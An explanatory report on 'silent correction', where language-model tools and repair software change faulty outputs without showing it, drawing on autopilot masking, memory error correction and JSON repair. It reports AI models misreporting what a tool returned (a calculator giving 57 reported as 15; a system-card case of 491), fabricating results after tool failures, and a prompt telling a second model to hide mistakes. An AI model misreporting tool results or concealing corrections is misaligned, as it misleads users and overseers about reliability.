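# Silent correction of faulty outputs by AI tools, and whether users and reviewers can see it

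## What counts as a silent correction

Software built on language models often corrects faulty results before anyone reads them, and often leaves no sign of the correction. *57 Is Actually 15*, an undated post on a developer's blog, gives a small example. The developer gave a language model a fake calculator that returned deliberately wrong answers. For 10 + 5, the calculator returned 57, but the model's reply to the user gave 15. For 100 × 2, it returned 242, and the reply gave 200.

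Both replies give the correct answer but misreport what the calculator returned, so a user who reads only the replies will go on believing that the calculator works.

This was an informal test of Llama 3.1 8B (a small model anyone can download from Meta) and similar lightweight models. The post shows a handful of exchanges and gives no counts, and its author thinks the large hosted services do this less blatantly. The anecdote is useful because it shows every part of the problem, but controlled experiments with faulty tools are a better guide to how often it happens.

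### Models, tools and traces

A language model is a program that continues text. It cannot look up a record or operate a calculator by itself, so developers connect it to other programs, called tools. A tool call is the model's request to one of these tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model.

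OpenAI's *Function calling* uses a question about the weather in Paris as an example. The model requests a weather tool, with Paris as the location, and the tool might return `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`. The application passes this output to the model, which then writes a sentence telling the user that the temperature is 25C. The user normally sees only that sentence, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the tool's output. According to the guide, the model "will interpret that string as needed". This is the step at which 57 became 15.

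The line in braces is JSON, a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets it out as an internet standard. Developers ask models for JSON when another program will read the output. The rules for brackets, quotation marks and commas are strict, and a single missing bracket can make the whole text unreadable to that program, so many developers put repair software between the model and the program.

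An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it has an answer or stops without one. The agents tested in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) took about 11 steps per run. A fault can arise at any of those steps, and a later step can repair it before a person sees anything.

Many models also write out working text, called a reasoning trace, on the way to an answer. The trace is the natural place to look for a correction, but most people who might look can't see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers who use its Claude models never receive the raw trace. They can get a summary written by a different model, though on newer models they have to request it, and the full text is returned only in encrypted form. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text of its hosted models, though developers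 can see how much of it there was. For its downloadable gpt-oss models, however, the convention in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is to return the raw trace unless the developer opts out.

### The definition

A silent correction is a change to a faulty result that is not apparent from what a given person ordinarily receives.

A silent correction requires a raw output, meaning the result as first produced, before any correction (57 in the calculator case). The raw output has to be faulty by some standard, which may be arithmetic, a file format or the facts. Something then has to change it, though the change need not succeed. For example, the same developer built a clock tool that ran 128 years fast, and it returned Monday, November 26, 2153. The model's reply kept the weekday, date and time but changed the year to 2024. The correct year was 2025 (128 years before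 2153), and the weekday was also wrong for 2024, when November 26 was a Tuesday. This silent change was a wrong repair, meaning a correction that yields a well-formed but false or incomplete result.

Calling a correction "silent" always requires saying who can't see it, because users, reviewers, auditors and investigators receive different information. The user reads the reply. A reviewer, who may be a person or a program, checks work before anyone accepts it. An auditor checks the system later, and an investigator reconstructs a particular failure. In the calculator test, the correction was silent to anyone reading only the replies but obvious to the developer, who could see each tool response just above the reply.

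The word "ordinarily" also matters, because a model may reveal a correction when asked about it. When the developer asked the model to list its two earlier results, it repeated 15 and 200, then added a note that the tool responses had shown 57 and 242. A user with no reason to suspect the calculator has no reason to ask, so the correction stays silent for that user.

The definition excludes cases where the model replaces a correct tool output with a wrong figure it expected, because this introduces an error instead of correcting one. The developer imagines a health app in which a sensor correctly reads 160 heartbeats a minute, but the model reports 80 because that is a more usual figure. To the user, this looks exactly like the calculator case, which is a large part of why the harmless-looking cases deserve attention.

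### Three questions that sort the cases

The corrector may be a program that surrounds the model, a second model, or the same model that made the fault. In the calculator case, a tool made the fault and the model that read its output corrected it. The type of corrector matters mostly because it affects what evidence survives. A repair program follows rules that an engineer can read, and the engineer can have it record every change. A model that swaps a number while composing a sentence leaves no evidence unless it happens to mention the swap or other software kept the original.

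A form repair is meant to change only the format, as when a program supplies a missing bracket, while a content correction changes information in the result, such as a number or a name. A form repair can still produce a wrong result. If a list of customers breaks off halfway, closing the bracket produces a valid list with half the customers missing, and the next program to read it cannot detect the omission.

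Whether a user can find out about a correction depends on what the reply discloses. For everyone else, it depends on what records exist. Access to a complete reasoning trace would help, but it might not settle whether a correction took place. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that planted wrong numbers in the worked reasoning for maths word problems and examined how models recovered the right answer. In some recoveries the model's text identified the error, but in others the right answer appeared without any mention of it.

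It is less certain how common these unspoken recoveries are when no one has planted an error. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of evidence on whether traces reflect what models compute, describes them as frequent in multi-step maths. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them and found none, except where the model had probably seen the question in training. The two papers partly agree, because the review also attributes the recoveries to memorised knowledge. A model that already knows the answer can reach it despite a bad step, and the trace then includes the bad step but omits what replaced it.

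### Neighbouring problems

Fabrication is the easiest thing to confuse with silent correction because the replies can be identical, but a fabricated answer isn't based on any valid result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an account balance when the banking tool returns a garbled string in place of the amount. An honest reply reports that the service returned an unreadable value, while a fabricated one states a balance of $4,182.30. The calculator's user also received a number that the tool never returned, but that number, 15, came from sound arithmetic.

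Sometimes an assistant claims a result without calling a tool at all. *ToolCritic* (2025) includes a scripted dialogue in which an assistant confirms that an alarm is set although it never called the alarm tool, and *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures this kind of fabrication. These cases have no raw output, so there is nothing to correct.

In an undetected failure, no person or system notices the fault, and it stays in the result. One of the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested read a file of revenue figures through a faulty tool that returned only half the rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call the way the agent took in the bad data "silent ingestion". They grade the answer as a fabrication, a category that for them includes any wrong value asserted as fact.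 This report uses "fabrication" more narrowly and classes the answer as an undetected failure, because the total rested on real but incomplete data and the error was never corrected.

Deliberate concealment also involves an intent to mislead, which is hard to establish from a model's reply alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a published account of the model's testing) describes a case much like the calculator example. A tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and then used that answer instead of the tool's in its reply. They concluded that the substitution did not come from an intention to deceive.

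The researchers also found that internal features they associate with deception became active just after the model wrote 491. They interpreted this as a sign that the model had then detected that its own statement was misleading. The tracing therefore gives fairly good evidence that the substitution itself was not deceptive, but it does not show whether leaving the sentence in place amounts to concealment.

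Intent is much easier to identify when someone has written it down. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a small model writes the opening words of a reply and a second model continues from there. If the opening is wrong, the second model's instructions are to avoid words such as "incorrect" and change direction: "Do NOT explain the mistake. Just pivot." If the opening is absurd, the second model is supposed to continue as though it had been a joke. The user can still read the faulty opening, so an attentive one may work out what happened. But the disguise is deliberate, so it belongs at least partly under concealment, even if the motive is good-natured.

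Content moderation enforces rules about what the system may say, whereas a correction responds to a fault. A filter may therefore block text that is accurate. OpenAI reflects this distinction in what it returns to developers, labeling a response cut short by the content filter differently from one that reached the length limit. Moderation can also be silent if the application doesn't pass the label on to the user.

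### Hard cases

A spell-checker that underlines a doubtful word doesn't correct it, but leaves any change to the writer. Autocorrect on a phone changes the word itself. The sender can watch this happen but the recipient can't, so the correction is silent only to the recipient.

Standard JSON forbids a trailing comma, which is a comma after the last item in a list. A repair program will typically delete the comma, which does not change the data. If the receiving program required standard JSON, the deletion is still a silent correction, though it is the mildest kind of form repair. JSON5, an extended version of the format, allows the comma, so under that standard there was no fault to correct.

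A program may also read the text with the stray comma and leave it unaltered. *JSON parser grammar*, a developers' discussion, quotes the JSON specification as letting a parser (a program that reads the format) "accept non-JSON forms or extensions". Firefox's parser accepted trailing commas until its developers changed it in 2010, according to *SpiderMonkey JSON change* (2010). Before then, a page with a stray comma worked in Firefox. This was tolerance of a fault, not correction, because nothing had changed the text, but tolerance can hide a fault just as well as correction can.

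A retry also counts as a silent correction, even though it replaces the faulty output instead of editing it. For example, an agent queries a database, gets an error because the database is locked, tries again and succeeds. Even if an error message is not a result, it is a faulty response, and the user receives an answer built on its replacement with no sign of the first attempt. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, temporary faults of this kind cleared on half of the retries, and a run that recovered and got the right answer was recorded simply as correct. That is a fair way to grade an answer, but anyone who wanted to know how often the database locked would need the record of calls.

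The last case is a correction that goes into a log nobody reads. A correction log keeps the raw output, the corrected output and what made the change. The definition depends on what a person receives, not on whether they read it. If the auditor receives the log in the ordinary course of the job, the correction is not silent to the auditor, even if the file sits unopened for a year; the failure is then in the auditing. The correction is still silent to the user, who never gets the log. If the log is in a storage system the auditor doesn't know about, the correction is silent to the auditor as well, though an investigator who knows where to search could still recover it. Many products may not keep such a log at all. The developer who built the rigged calculator also reviewed competitors' apps, and reports finding none that preserved what the tools had returned, so a correction in one of those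 apps is silent to everybody and can't be recovered later.

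## Why a corrected fault can still matter

The user who received 15 when the calculator had returned 57 got the right answer, and most users would want nothing more. The case against silent correction therefore depends on effects beyond the single reply, mainly masking, which is the loss of evidence about faults when something corrects them before anyone counts them.

The argument goes like this:

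1. People judge a system's reliability partly by the faults they see.
2. Correction takes faults out of sight.
3. Some corrections are wrong, and a wrong repair usually looks like a good result.
4. So people who see only corrected results overrate the system, and when it gets worse they notice late.

When corrections are hidden, people overrate the system even if every correction is right. If a correction is wrong, that misjudgment also leads someone to rely on a bad result.

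### A worked example

Suppose 500 of a model's 10,000 outputs are faulty. A corrector acts on 450 of these and repairs 96% of them correctly, which leaves 50 visible faults and 18 wrong repairs that look fine. If the model then gets worse and produces 1,000 faults, and the corrector acts on 950 of them with the same accuracy, there are still 50 visible faults, but the number of wrong repairs rises to 38.

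| | Before the decline | After: corrector catches all the new faults | After: corrector still catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty raw outputs | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrector acts on | 450 | 950 | 900 |
| Right repairs | 432 | 912 | 864 |
| Wrong repairs | 18 | 38 | 36 |
| Visible faults | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All bad results reaching the user | 68 | 88 | 136 |

A user who counts visible faults would put the error rate at 0.5% both before and after the decline. That is slightly below the true rate of bad results, which rose from 0.68% to 0.88%, but far below the model's own fault rate, which rose from ten to twenty times the visible rate.

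The numbers are invented, and the steady count of 50 visible faults depends on the convenient assumption that the corrector catches every additional fault. That could happen if the additional faults are all of one kind that the corrector handles well, such as missing brackets. If the corrector keeps catching 90% of faults, as in the last column, visible faults double along with the raw ones, and an attentive user could in principle notice.

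People would still take longer to notice a decline if the tool corrected most of its faults. Someone who looks through 200 raw outputs should find about 10 faults before the decline and 20 after it, which is a fairly noticeable change. In 200 corrected outputs, the same person should find one visible fault before and two after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary assumptions therefore support the claim that people notice the decline late, but special assumptions are needed to claim that they see no change at all.

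Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain in early August, but the company found it hard to tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints became more frequent. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that its own tests missed the problem in part "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". By the developer's own account, then, the model's recoveries helped to hide the decline. Anthropic gives other reasons too, and its privacy rules also made the complaints harder to investigate.

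### Does only the final result matter?

In the example, the corrector cuts bad results from 500 to 68, and from 1,000 to 88 after the decline, so it would be foolish to reject it on principle. One could argue that the corrected faults don't matter as long as the final results are good.

The corrector has replaced 450 visible faults with 18 hidden ones. If a hidden error does *k* times as much harm as a visible one, this reduces the total harm as long as 18 × *k* is less than 450, or *k* is below 25. A visible fault may only require a second attempt. But if a company sends its invoices from a customer list that is missing half the names, that hidden error does more harm than 25 second attempts would. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, the reply that only results matter is probably right.

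The reply also depends on the corrector always being present and always working. A developer who moves the worsened model to a product without a corrector gets 1,000 faults per 10,000 outputs, after months of seeing 50. A corrector that stays in place may still reach its limit, the failure that worried people who studied automation in factories and aircraft.

### Automatic control that hides a failure

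*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about industrial process plants, where automatic controllers hold quantities such as temperature at a target. If a heater slowly fails, the controller drives it harder, so the temperature hardly changes and the operator sees nothing unusual. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and wrote that, as a result, trends "do not become apparent until they are beyond control".

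Bainbridge thought it impossible for a person to keep watch over automatic equipment. She cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. She wanted the equipment itself to watch for unusual movements. She also argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than have computers whose performance declines gradually under strain, because gradual decline is hard to monitor.

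Most software that corrects a model's output is designed to do the opposite of what Bainbridge advises, and for good reason, since its purpose is to keep the product working. Her advice is easier to follow in a plant that can shut down cheaply. She recognized this, and pointed out that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilized rather than switched off.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed missing feedback rather than automation itself. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands over control, first to an autopilot and then to a human first officer. If the plane starts pulling to one side, the autopilot compensates without comment. The first officer would compensate too, but would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Both keep the plane level, but the captain learns that something is wrong only from the first officer.

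Norman also described a real case, from a voluntary report to NASA in 1987. An airliner had leveled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that fuel tank 3 was going down, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. While he went to the cabin to look at the wing, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer switch off the autopilot. The plane began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

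The crew could have seen this, because the autopilot turns the same wheel that the pilots use. Norman concluded that something had to draw the crew's attention to the information, because having it somewhere in the cockpit was not enough. But he warned against just adding more alarms, which were already numerous and unreliable, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to present such feedback well.

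He later summed up the paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" because, as Norman explained, supervisors learn to be complacent. Experiments on trust test this psychological claim better than anecdotes from cockpits.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman's best-known example is a 1985 accident. In his short version, a Boeing 747 slowly lost power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The crew, in his telling, had been unaware of the problem and then had too little time to work out its cause. The official investigation's findings differed in a way that affects what masking means.

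*China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles on February 19, 1985, with 274 people aboard. The plane was flying on autopilot at about 41,000 feet, some 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. After some turbulence, the throttles moved forward to regain speed. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing did not, and it flamed out at about 10:12:42.

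With more thrust on the left than on the right, the plane tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it relied on the control surfaces on the wings and turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The flight recorder captured both the wheel and the result:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
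|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

For the first 73 seconds in this table, the autopilot's correction more than tripled while the aircraft's bank barely changed. Then the autopilot could not correct any further. The plane was already out of control when the captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50. It rolled all the way over, fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds and leveled out at about 9,500 feet. It landed in San Francisco with large pieces of its tail missing. Two people were seriously injured.

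The crew knew the engine had lost thrust, because the flight engineer had told the captain and they had tried to restart it. The first officer had also warned that the plane was losing speed. The NTSB judged that the crew had more than enough time to react, and noted that the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, both of which continued without further incident. It listed the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments properly as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

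The autopilot had hidden how much correction the fault required. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Until about 10:14, the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude would have looked almost normal, and the heading had shifted by only about 4°. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only clear sign was the wheel, which the captain did not regularly check.

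Masking does not explain the whole accident. The autopilot delayed the warning, but from 10:13:58 the growing bank was visible on an instrument right beside the airspeed indicator, and the captain missed it for most of a minute because he was watching the airspeed. The accident also suggests that telling people about a fault may not be enough if they can't see how much correction the system is applying to contain it.

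### Counting what the corrector does

The best objection to the claim that correction destroys evidence is that a corrector can count its own corrections, as error-correcting computer memory routinely does. Bits in memory occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reliability, Availability and Serviceability (RAS)* describes a server module that stores 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data, computed from those 64. When the processor reads the data, the memory controller uses the extra bits to check for an error and restores the original if few enough bits have flipped.

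The correction is silent to the program that requested the data, which receives the right value and no sign of an error. An administrator can still see it, because the controller records the event and Linux keeps a running count for each memory module. The documentation describes corrected errors as early signs that a module is beginning to fail, which allow an administrator to replace it before it loses any data. The same document also says that corrected errors do not always lead to uncorrectable ones.

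In the worked example, a counter would have shown corrections rising from 450 to 950, revealing the decline immediately. It would not have revealed the wrong repairs, because it would have counted each of them as a correction. A count also helps only if somebody looks at it or sets an alarm on it. Bainbridge noted that one classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

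Other memory chips correct errors internally without reporting the corrections or exposing the check bits. Patel, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)*, explain that manufacturers adopted this design because single-bit errors become more frequent as memory cells shrink, and without correction fewer chips would be fit to sell. Manufacturers also keep the exact method secret because it could reveal how many of their chips are faulty when they leave the factory. As a result, two chips can look equally reliable to a buyer even though their cells fail at different rates.

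Patel and colleagues reconstructed some of the missing evidence. This type of memory must be refreshed constantly to hold its data, so they paused the refresh and let cells fail in patterns they had chosen. They then recorded where the chip wrongly changed bits that had been correct, and used a solver to work out which correction method would produce exactly those mistakes. They applied the technique to 80 chips from three manufacturers. The solver took a median of 57 hours on typical 128-bit designs, and because the manufacturers keep their correction methods secret, the researchers could confirm the technique's accuracy only in simulation.

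Engineers who buy such chips may be too cautious rather than overconfident. The thesis *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) describes system designers who know that they can't see the raw errors, so they assume the worst and often build in more protection than they would otherwise need. The masking argument, that hidden correction makes people overconfident, therefore applies best to people who don't know about the correction.

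More recent memory restores part of the count. Jose (2025), in *Scrub Control*, describes a feature of the DDR5 memory standard that lets a chip correct single-bit errors internally while still making error counts available. But the feature masks any count below a selected threshold, which can be 256, 1,024 or 4,096 errors per gigabit of memory (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). An administrator using any of these settings would not see an increase from 100 to 200 errors per gigabit.

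### Repairs that lose nothing

Some corrections restore the original data exactly. If one bit has flipped, a suitable error-correcting code can identify it and flip it back. Deleting a stray comma from JSON also leaves the data unchanged. If all 450 repairs in the worked example were of this kind, the only bad results left would be the 50 visible faults.

The guarantee covers only the kind of fault the corrector was built to fix. If two bits flip in a memory chip designed to fix one, the chip may "correct" a third bit that was sound. Patel and colleagues call this hardware form of a wrong repair a miscorrection. They also cite earlier work on systems with a second, stronger corrector outside the chip. After a miscorrection inside the chip, the outer corrector may miss an error it would otherwise have detected.

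Software can go wrong in the same way. If a tool closes the bracket on the truncated customer list, the list can pass a later check for valid JSON, which was the only step likely to have stopped the incomplete list.

Even a perfect repair removes information that the developer might want. If a model suddenly drops twice as many brackets, it may have changed in other ways too, and the missing brackets may be the easiest warning sign to detect. Lossless repairs are therefore worth counting, though there is little reason to trouble users with them.

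### The argument over tolerant software

Internet engineers have argued for decades about whether a program should accept faulty input. Jon Postel argued for tolerance in January 1980, in RFC 760, an early specification of the Internet Protocol. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) He wrote that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". People now call this Postel's principle, or the robustness principle. His reason was that readers might interpret the specification in different ways, even though it was meant to be explicit.

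A later statement of internet design principles went further and advised programs to "discard faulty input silently" when in doubt. Some engineers go further still and think a program should process a faulty message according to what the sender probably meant. JSON repair software does more or less this with a model's output.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against routinely accepting unexpected input, because they think this "conceals problems, making it harder, if not impossible, to fix them later". They agree that software has to survive defects and attacks, and that tolerance suited the early internet, when getting an imperfect protocol into use was worth more than perfecting it on paper.

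The harm from accepting faulty output can build up over time. One program sends something slightly wrong and others accept it, so its developers never learn of the mistake. Once enough copies are in use, every new program has to accommodate the error, which becomes part of the standard in practice. For example, the opening message in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, can carry a list of extensions in any order, but some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last extension was empty. Developers of client software had to learn about this bug and arrange their messages to avoid triggering it.

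The masking argument is mostly about people misjudging a system, but tolerating a fault also takes away the pressure to repair its source. Thomson and Schinazi often prefer a program to stop with an error, because an error gets attention, and they want the error message to go to whoever made the mistake. Bainbridge recommended that failures be obvious for much the same reason forty years earlier.

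They allow several exceptions. Flexible rules may be right where ordinary people write the input, as with web pages. The original standard for BGP, the system networks use to share routes, required a program to reset its connection after an invalid update. Few programs did so, and many instead treated the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted that practice, with exact rules for each kind of error. Programs can therefore tolerate faults in a consistent way if the specification defines in advance how to handle them.

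The dispute continues. Thomson and Schinazi's text replaced an earlier draft that had a blunter name, "draft-thomson-postel-was-wrong". The Internet Architecture Board published the final version as advice, not as a standard. It recorded "broad but not unanimous approval" because some engineers doubted that the guidance applied as widely as it seemed to.

The RFC's advice may not apply to language models because, according to the RFC, it only makes sense where someone can update the faulty software. A developer who rents access to a model can't retrain it to close its brackets, so tolerating or repairing the output may be the only practical option. The developer can usually rewrite the instructions or switch models, but has no reason to do either without knowing how often the brackets are missing.

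## Software that repairs output before it arrives

The software that repairs a model's output largely determines whether developers learn how often the model leaves out brackets. This software may be a library inside the application or part of a gateway, a service that passes requests from many applications to models made by different companies. A typical repair begins by finding the JSON in the reply, fixing its syntax and converting values to the types the application expects. If the result is still unusable, the software may send the model its own output with an error message or try another model, though few products take all of these steps.

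### Extraction, syntax and types

Models asked for JSON often introduce it with a sentence or wrap it in code-block markers, so the software has to extract the data and discard the rest. OpenRouter's *Response Healing*, the documentation for the gateway's repair feature, gives the example "Here's the data you requested:", which can be removed harmlessly. But extraction would also delete a sentence like "I couldn't read the third amount, so I estimated it". A warning written as a comment inside the data can be lost too, because standard JSON doesn't allow comments and repair programs remove them.

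Most syntax fixes, such as deleting a stray comma, are harmless, but some faults are a sign that something is missing. According to Hex, the package site for the Elixir programming language, the repair library JsonRemedy turns `[1,2,3,...]` into `[1,2,3]`. The three dots are invalid JSON, but they may also be the only sign that the model left items out.

Some repairs have to add content. According to its PyPI page, the Python library *json_repair* can fill a gap with an empty string or with null, JSON's marker for "no value". A null amount shows fairly clearly that the figure is missing, though a later program might read it as zero.

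The same library can work from a schema, a description of the fields and types the application expects. It converts the text "1" to the number 1, or "yes" to true. This is usually harmless, but a converter that treats the product code "00712" as a number will lose the leading zeros. The library also drops fields that the schema forbids, even if the original JSON was valid. An optional "salvage" mode drops whole items that it can't fix. The documentation gives the example of a list of two records, one with a score of 85.6 and one with "N/A". Because the schema requires a number, the second record would disappear under the documented rules.

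The library normally returns only the repaired data, so the application can't distinguish a repaired record from one that was already sound. To see faults, developers must turn on a strict mode in advance, which stops with an error. A similar package for the Go language, listed on pkg.go.dev, also requires developers to opt in, by calling a separate function that returns a log with the repaired text.

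### An invoice with two lines missing

Suppose an application asks a model to copy an invoice with five line items into JSON. The application has capped the length of the reply, and the model reaches the cap after the third item:

```
{"invoice": "A-118", "lines": [
  {"item": "paper", "amount": 40},
  {"item": "toner", "amount": 95},
  {"item": "chair", "amount": 310}
```

A repair program adds `]}` and the text becomes valid JSON. The repaired JSON is missing a desk at 620 dollars and a lamp at 35, so an application that adds up the lines will pay 445 dollars on a bill for 1,100. The repair is wrong even though the program kept every character the model wrote. If the output had been cut off two characters earlier, the chair's price would have been recorded as 31 dollars instead of 310, and closing the brackets would still have produced valid JSON.

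Gateways differ in how they handle replies that were cut off. LLM Gateway's *Response Healing* includes "truncation completion", which adds the missing brackets to such a reply. According to OpenRouter's documentation, its feature can't repair a reply that hit the length cap. But one of the documentation's examples adds a closing bracket to a short record, and it's impossible to tell from the text alone whether the model omitted the bracket or reached the cap. To distinguish the two cases, a repair program has to check the label that providers such as OpenAI attach to a reply that reached its limit.

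Software can also stop with an error instead of repairing the output. Instructor, a Python library for getting structured data out of models, raises a specific error for truncated output and attaches the model's last response. Someone could then increase the output limit and run the invoice again.

LLM Gateway advises developers to validate critical data themselves, but its sample check only tests that a name is present and is text. A similar check on the invoice would pass because the three remaining lines are correct. Comparing their sum with the invoice's printed total would catch the error if the model writes the total before the lines, but if the total comes last, the truncation removes it too.

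### Response Healing and its figures

OpenRouter launched Response Healing on December 18, 2025. Developers have to switch it on, and it works only when the request asks for JSON and the reply arrives all at once instead of piece by piece. Atallah (2025), in *Response Healing*, gave results for 18 models, including these five:

| Model | Requests | Valid before | Valid after | Defects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
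| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.62 million | 99.61% | 99.92% | 80.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 488,000 | 92.89% | 94.87% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 196,000 | 82.54% | 97.39% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 155,000 | 98.22% | 98.40% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 113,000 | 88.02% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

"Valid" here means only that a program can read the reply as JSON. Atallah acknowledges that the feature won't catch wrong field names or missing fields. It won't catch a false amount either. OpenRouter took the measurements as replies passed through and didn't store the replies, which is good for customers' privacy but means nobody can go back and check how many of the repairs were right.

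The announcement's title gives the reduction as "80%+", but it was smaller for half of the 18 models and about 64% across all their requests combined. For some models the reduction was much larger. By the published rates, roughly 13,500 of Qwen3 235B's replies were invalid before repair and about 20 afterwards.

These figures are also a real example of masking. Before repair, Qwen3 235B produced invalid JSON about 30 times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash. After repair, Qwen3's rate was 0.02% and Gemini's was 0.08%. A developer who compared the two models with repair turned on would conclude that Qwen3 was more reliable at producing valid JSON.

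By default, callers don't learn of a repair. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an optional request header that adds an account of what the gateway did. For a repair, the account includes whether the response improved and some lengths, but the documentation doesn't list the original text. The header is experimental, and OpenRouter warns developers not to build production tools on its exact fields. Replies from the gateway's cache of earlier replies never include the account.

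LLM Gateway logs the method of each repair, under names such as `truncation_completion`, and suggests that developers watch how often repairs occur. If developers can match log entries to particular invoices, they can tell from the method name alone which invoices to recheck.

### Asking the model again

Software can also ask the model to correct its own output. It checks the output against the schema and sends the model a list of errors, often with the faulty output. The model writes a new version, and the cycle repeats until a version passes or the attempts run out. Each new version may change any part of the output, including values that were already correct.

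The documentation for pyconveyor, a library that works this way, includes a sample message to a model that had extracted a record linking the bacterium *Ideonella sakaiensis* to PET plastic, but had left the list of evidence empty and omitted a required confidence field. The message states that the list needs at least one item and asks for a corrected version. If the model overlooked evidence in its source, the second attempt will be better. But if the source contained none, the empty list was correct, and the easiest way to pass the check is to invent evidence. A schema that permits an empty list would remove that pressure.

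Whether a retry leaves a trace depends on which layer of software makes it. Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for a Python framework for building agents, distinguishes eight such layers. If the network layer or the provider's client software repeats a request, the message history doesn't show it. If an output fails validation, the error is added to the history, followed by the words "Fix the errors and try again." Pydantic also notes that reusing the history shows the model its old mistakes, and explains how to filter them out. Filtering may well help the model, but an application that saves only the filtered history loses the record of those mistakes.

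Unless a developer adds logging, Instructor's raw outputs are easiest to get when the failure is already obvious. If every attempt fails, Instructor raises an error with the details of each attempt, including the raw response where there is one. If the third attempt succeeds, it raises no such error, and the first two leave no record unless the developer has arranged for one. Instructor's *Hooks* lists the events to which a developer can attach logging, including each raw response and each failed validation.

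### Tool calls and substitute models

The arguments of a tool call, the values the model passes to the tool, are also JSON. Some gateways repair them whenever the repair feature is on, even if the developer asked for an ordinary text reply. A wrong repair can do more damage here because the tool acts on it. Suppose an agent is writing a call to delete the invoices that match `{"year": 2019, "status": "draft"}`, but its output stops after `2019`. Adding the closing brace produces a valid request to delete every invoice from that year. If the agent's history keeps only the repaired arguments, an investigator will find a well-formed request that the model appears to have written.

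Atallah reports that tool calls have very few syntax errors but many schema errors, so accidents of this kind may be rare. This pattern also suggests that asking the model again corrects more faulty tool calls than bracket repair does. Pydantic's retry message can identify the tool whose call failed, which makes these corrections easy to find in a complete history.

With model fallback, the gateway sends the request to a different provider or model after the first one fails. The second response contains nothing from the first, so there is no edit to inspect. OpenRouter's ordinary response includes a model name, which may reveal the switch, but the failed attempts appear only in the optional metadata. An attempt number above 1 in that metadata means that earlier attempts failed, and a list can give the provider, model and status for each attempt.

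Fallback usually helps the user, who gets an answer instead of an error. It is less welcome to a company that approved one model after careful testing, because some of its customers may be getting replies from a model it hasn't tested.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of repairing them. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the required format and scales up the others until they again add up to 1. This scaling is called renormalization:

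new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ α

Here α is the total old probability of all the allowed tokens. Forbidden tokens get a new probability of zero.

Suppose a model is reviewing an expense claim and gives "unclear" a probability of 0.90, "approved" 0.07 and "rejected" 0.03. (For simplicity, each word is one token.) If the schema allows only "approved" and "rejected", α is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. The probability of "approved" becomes 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 0.70, and that of "rejected" becomes 0.30. If the software always picks the most likely token, the application receives "approved" every time, even though the model gave "unclear" a probability of 0.90.

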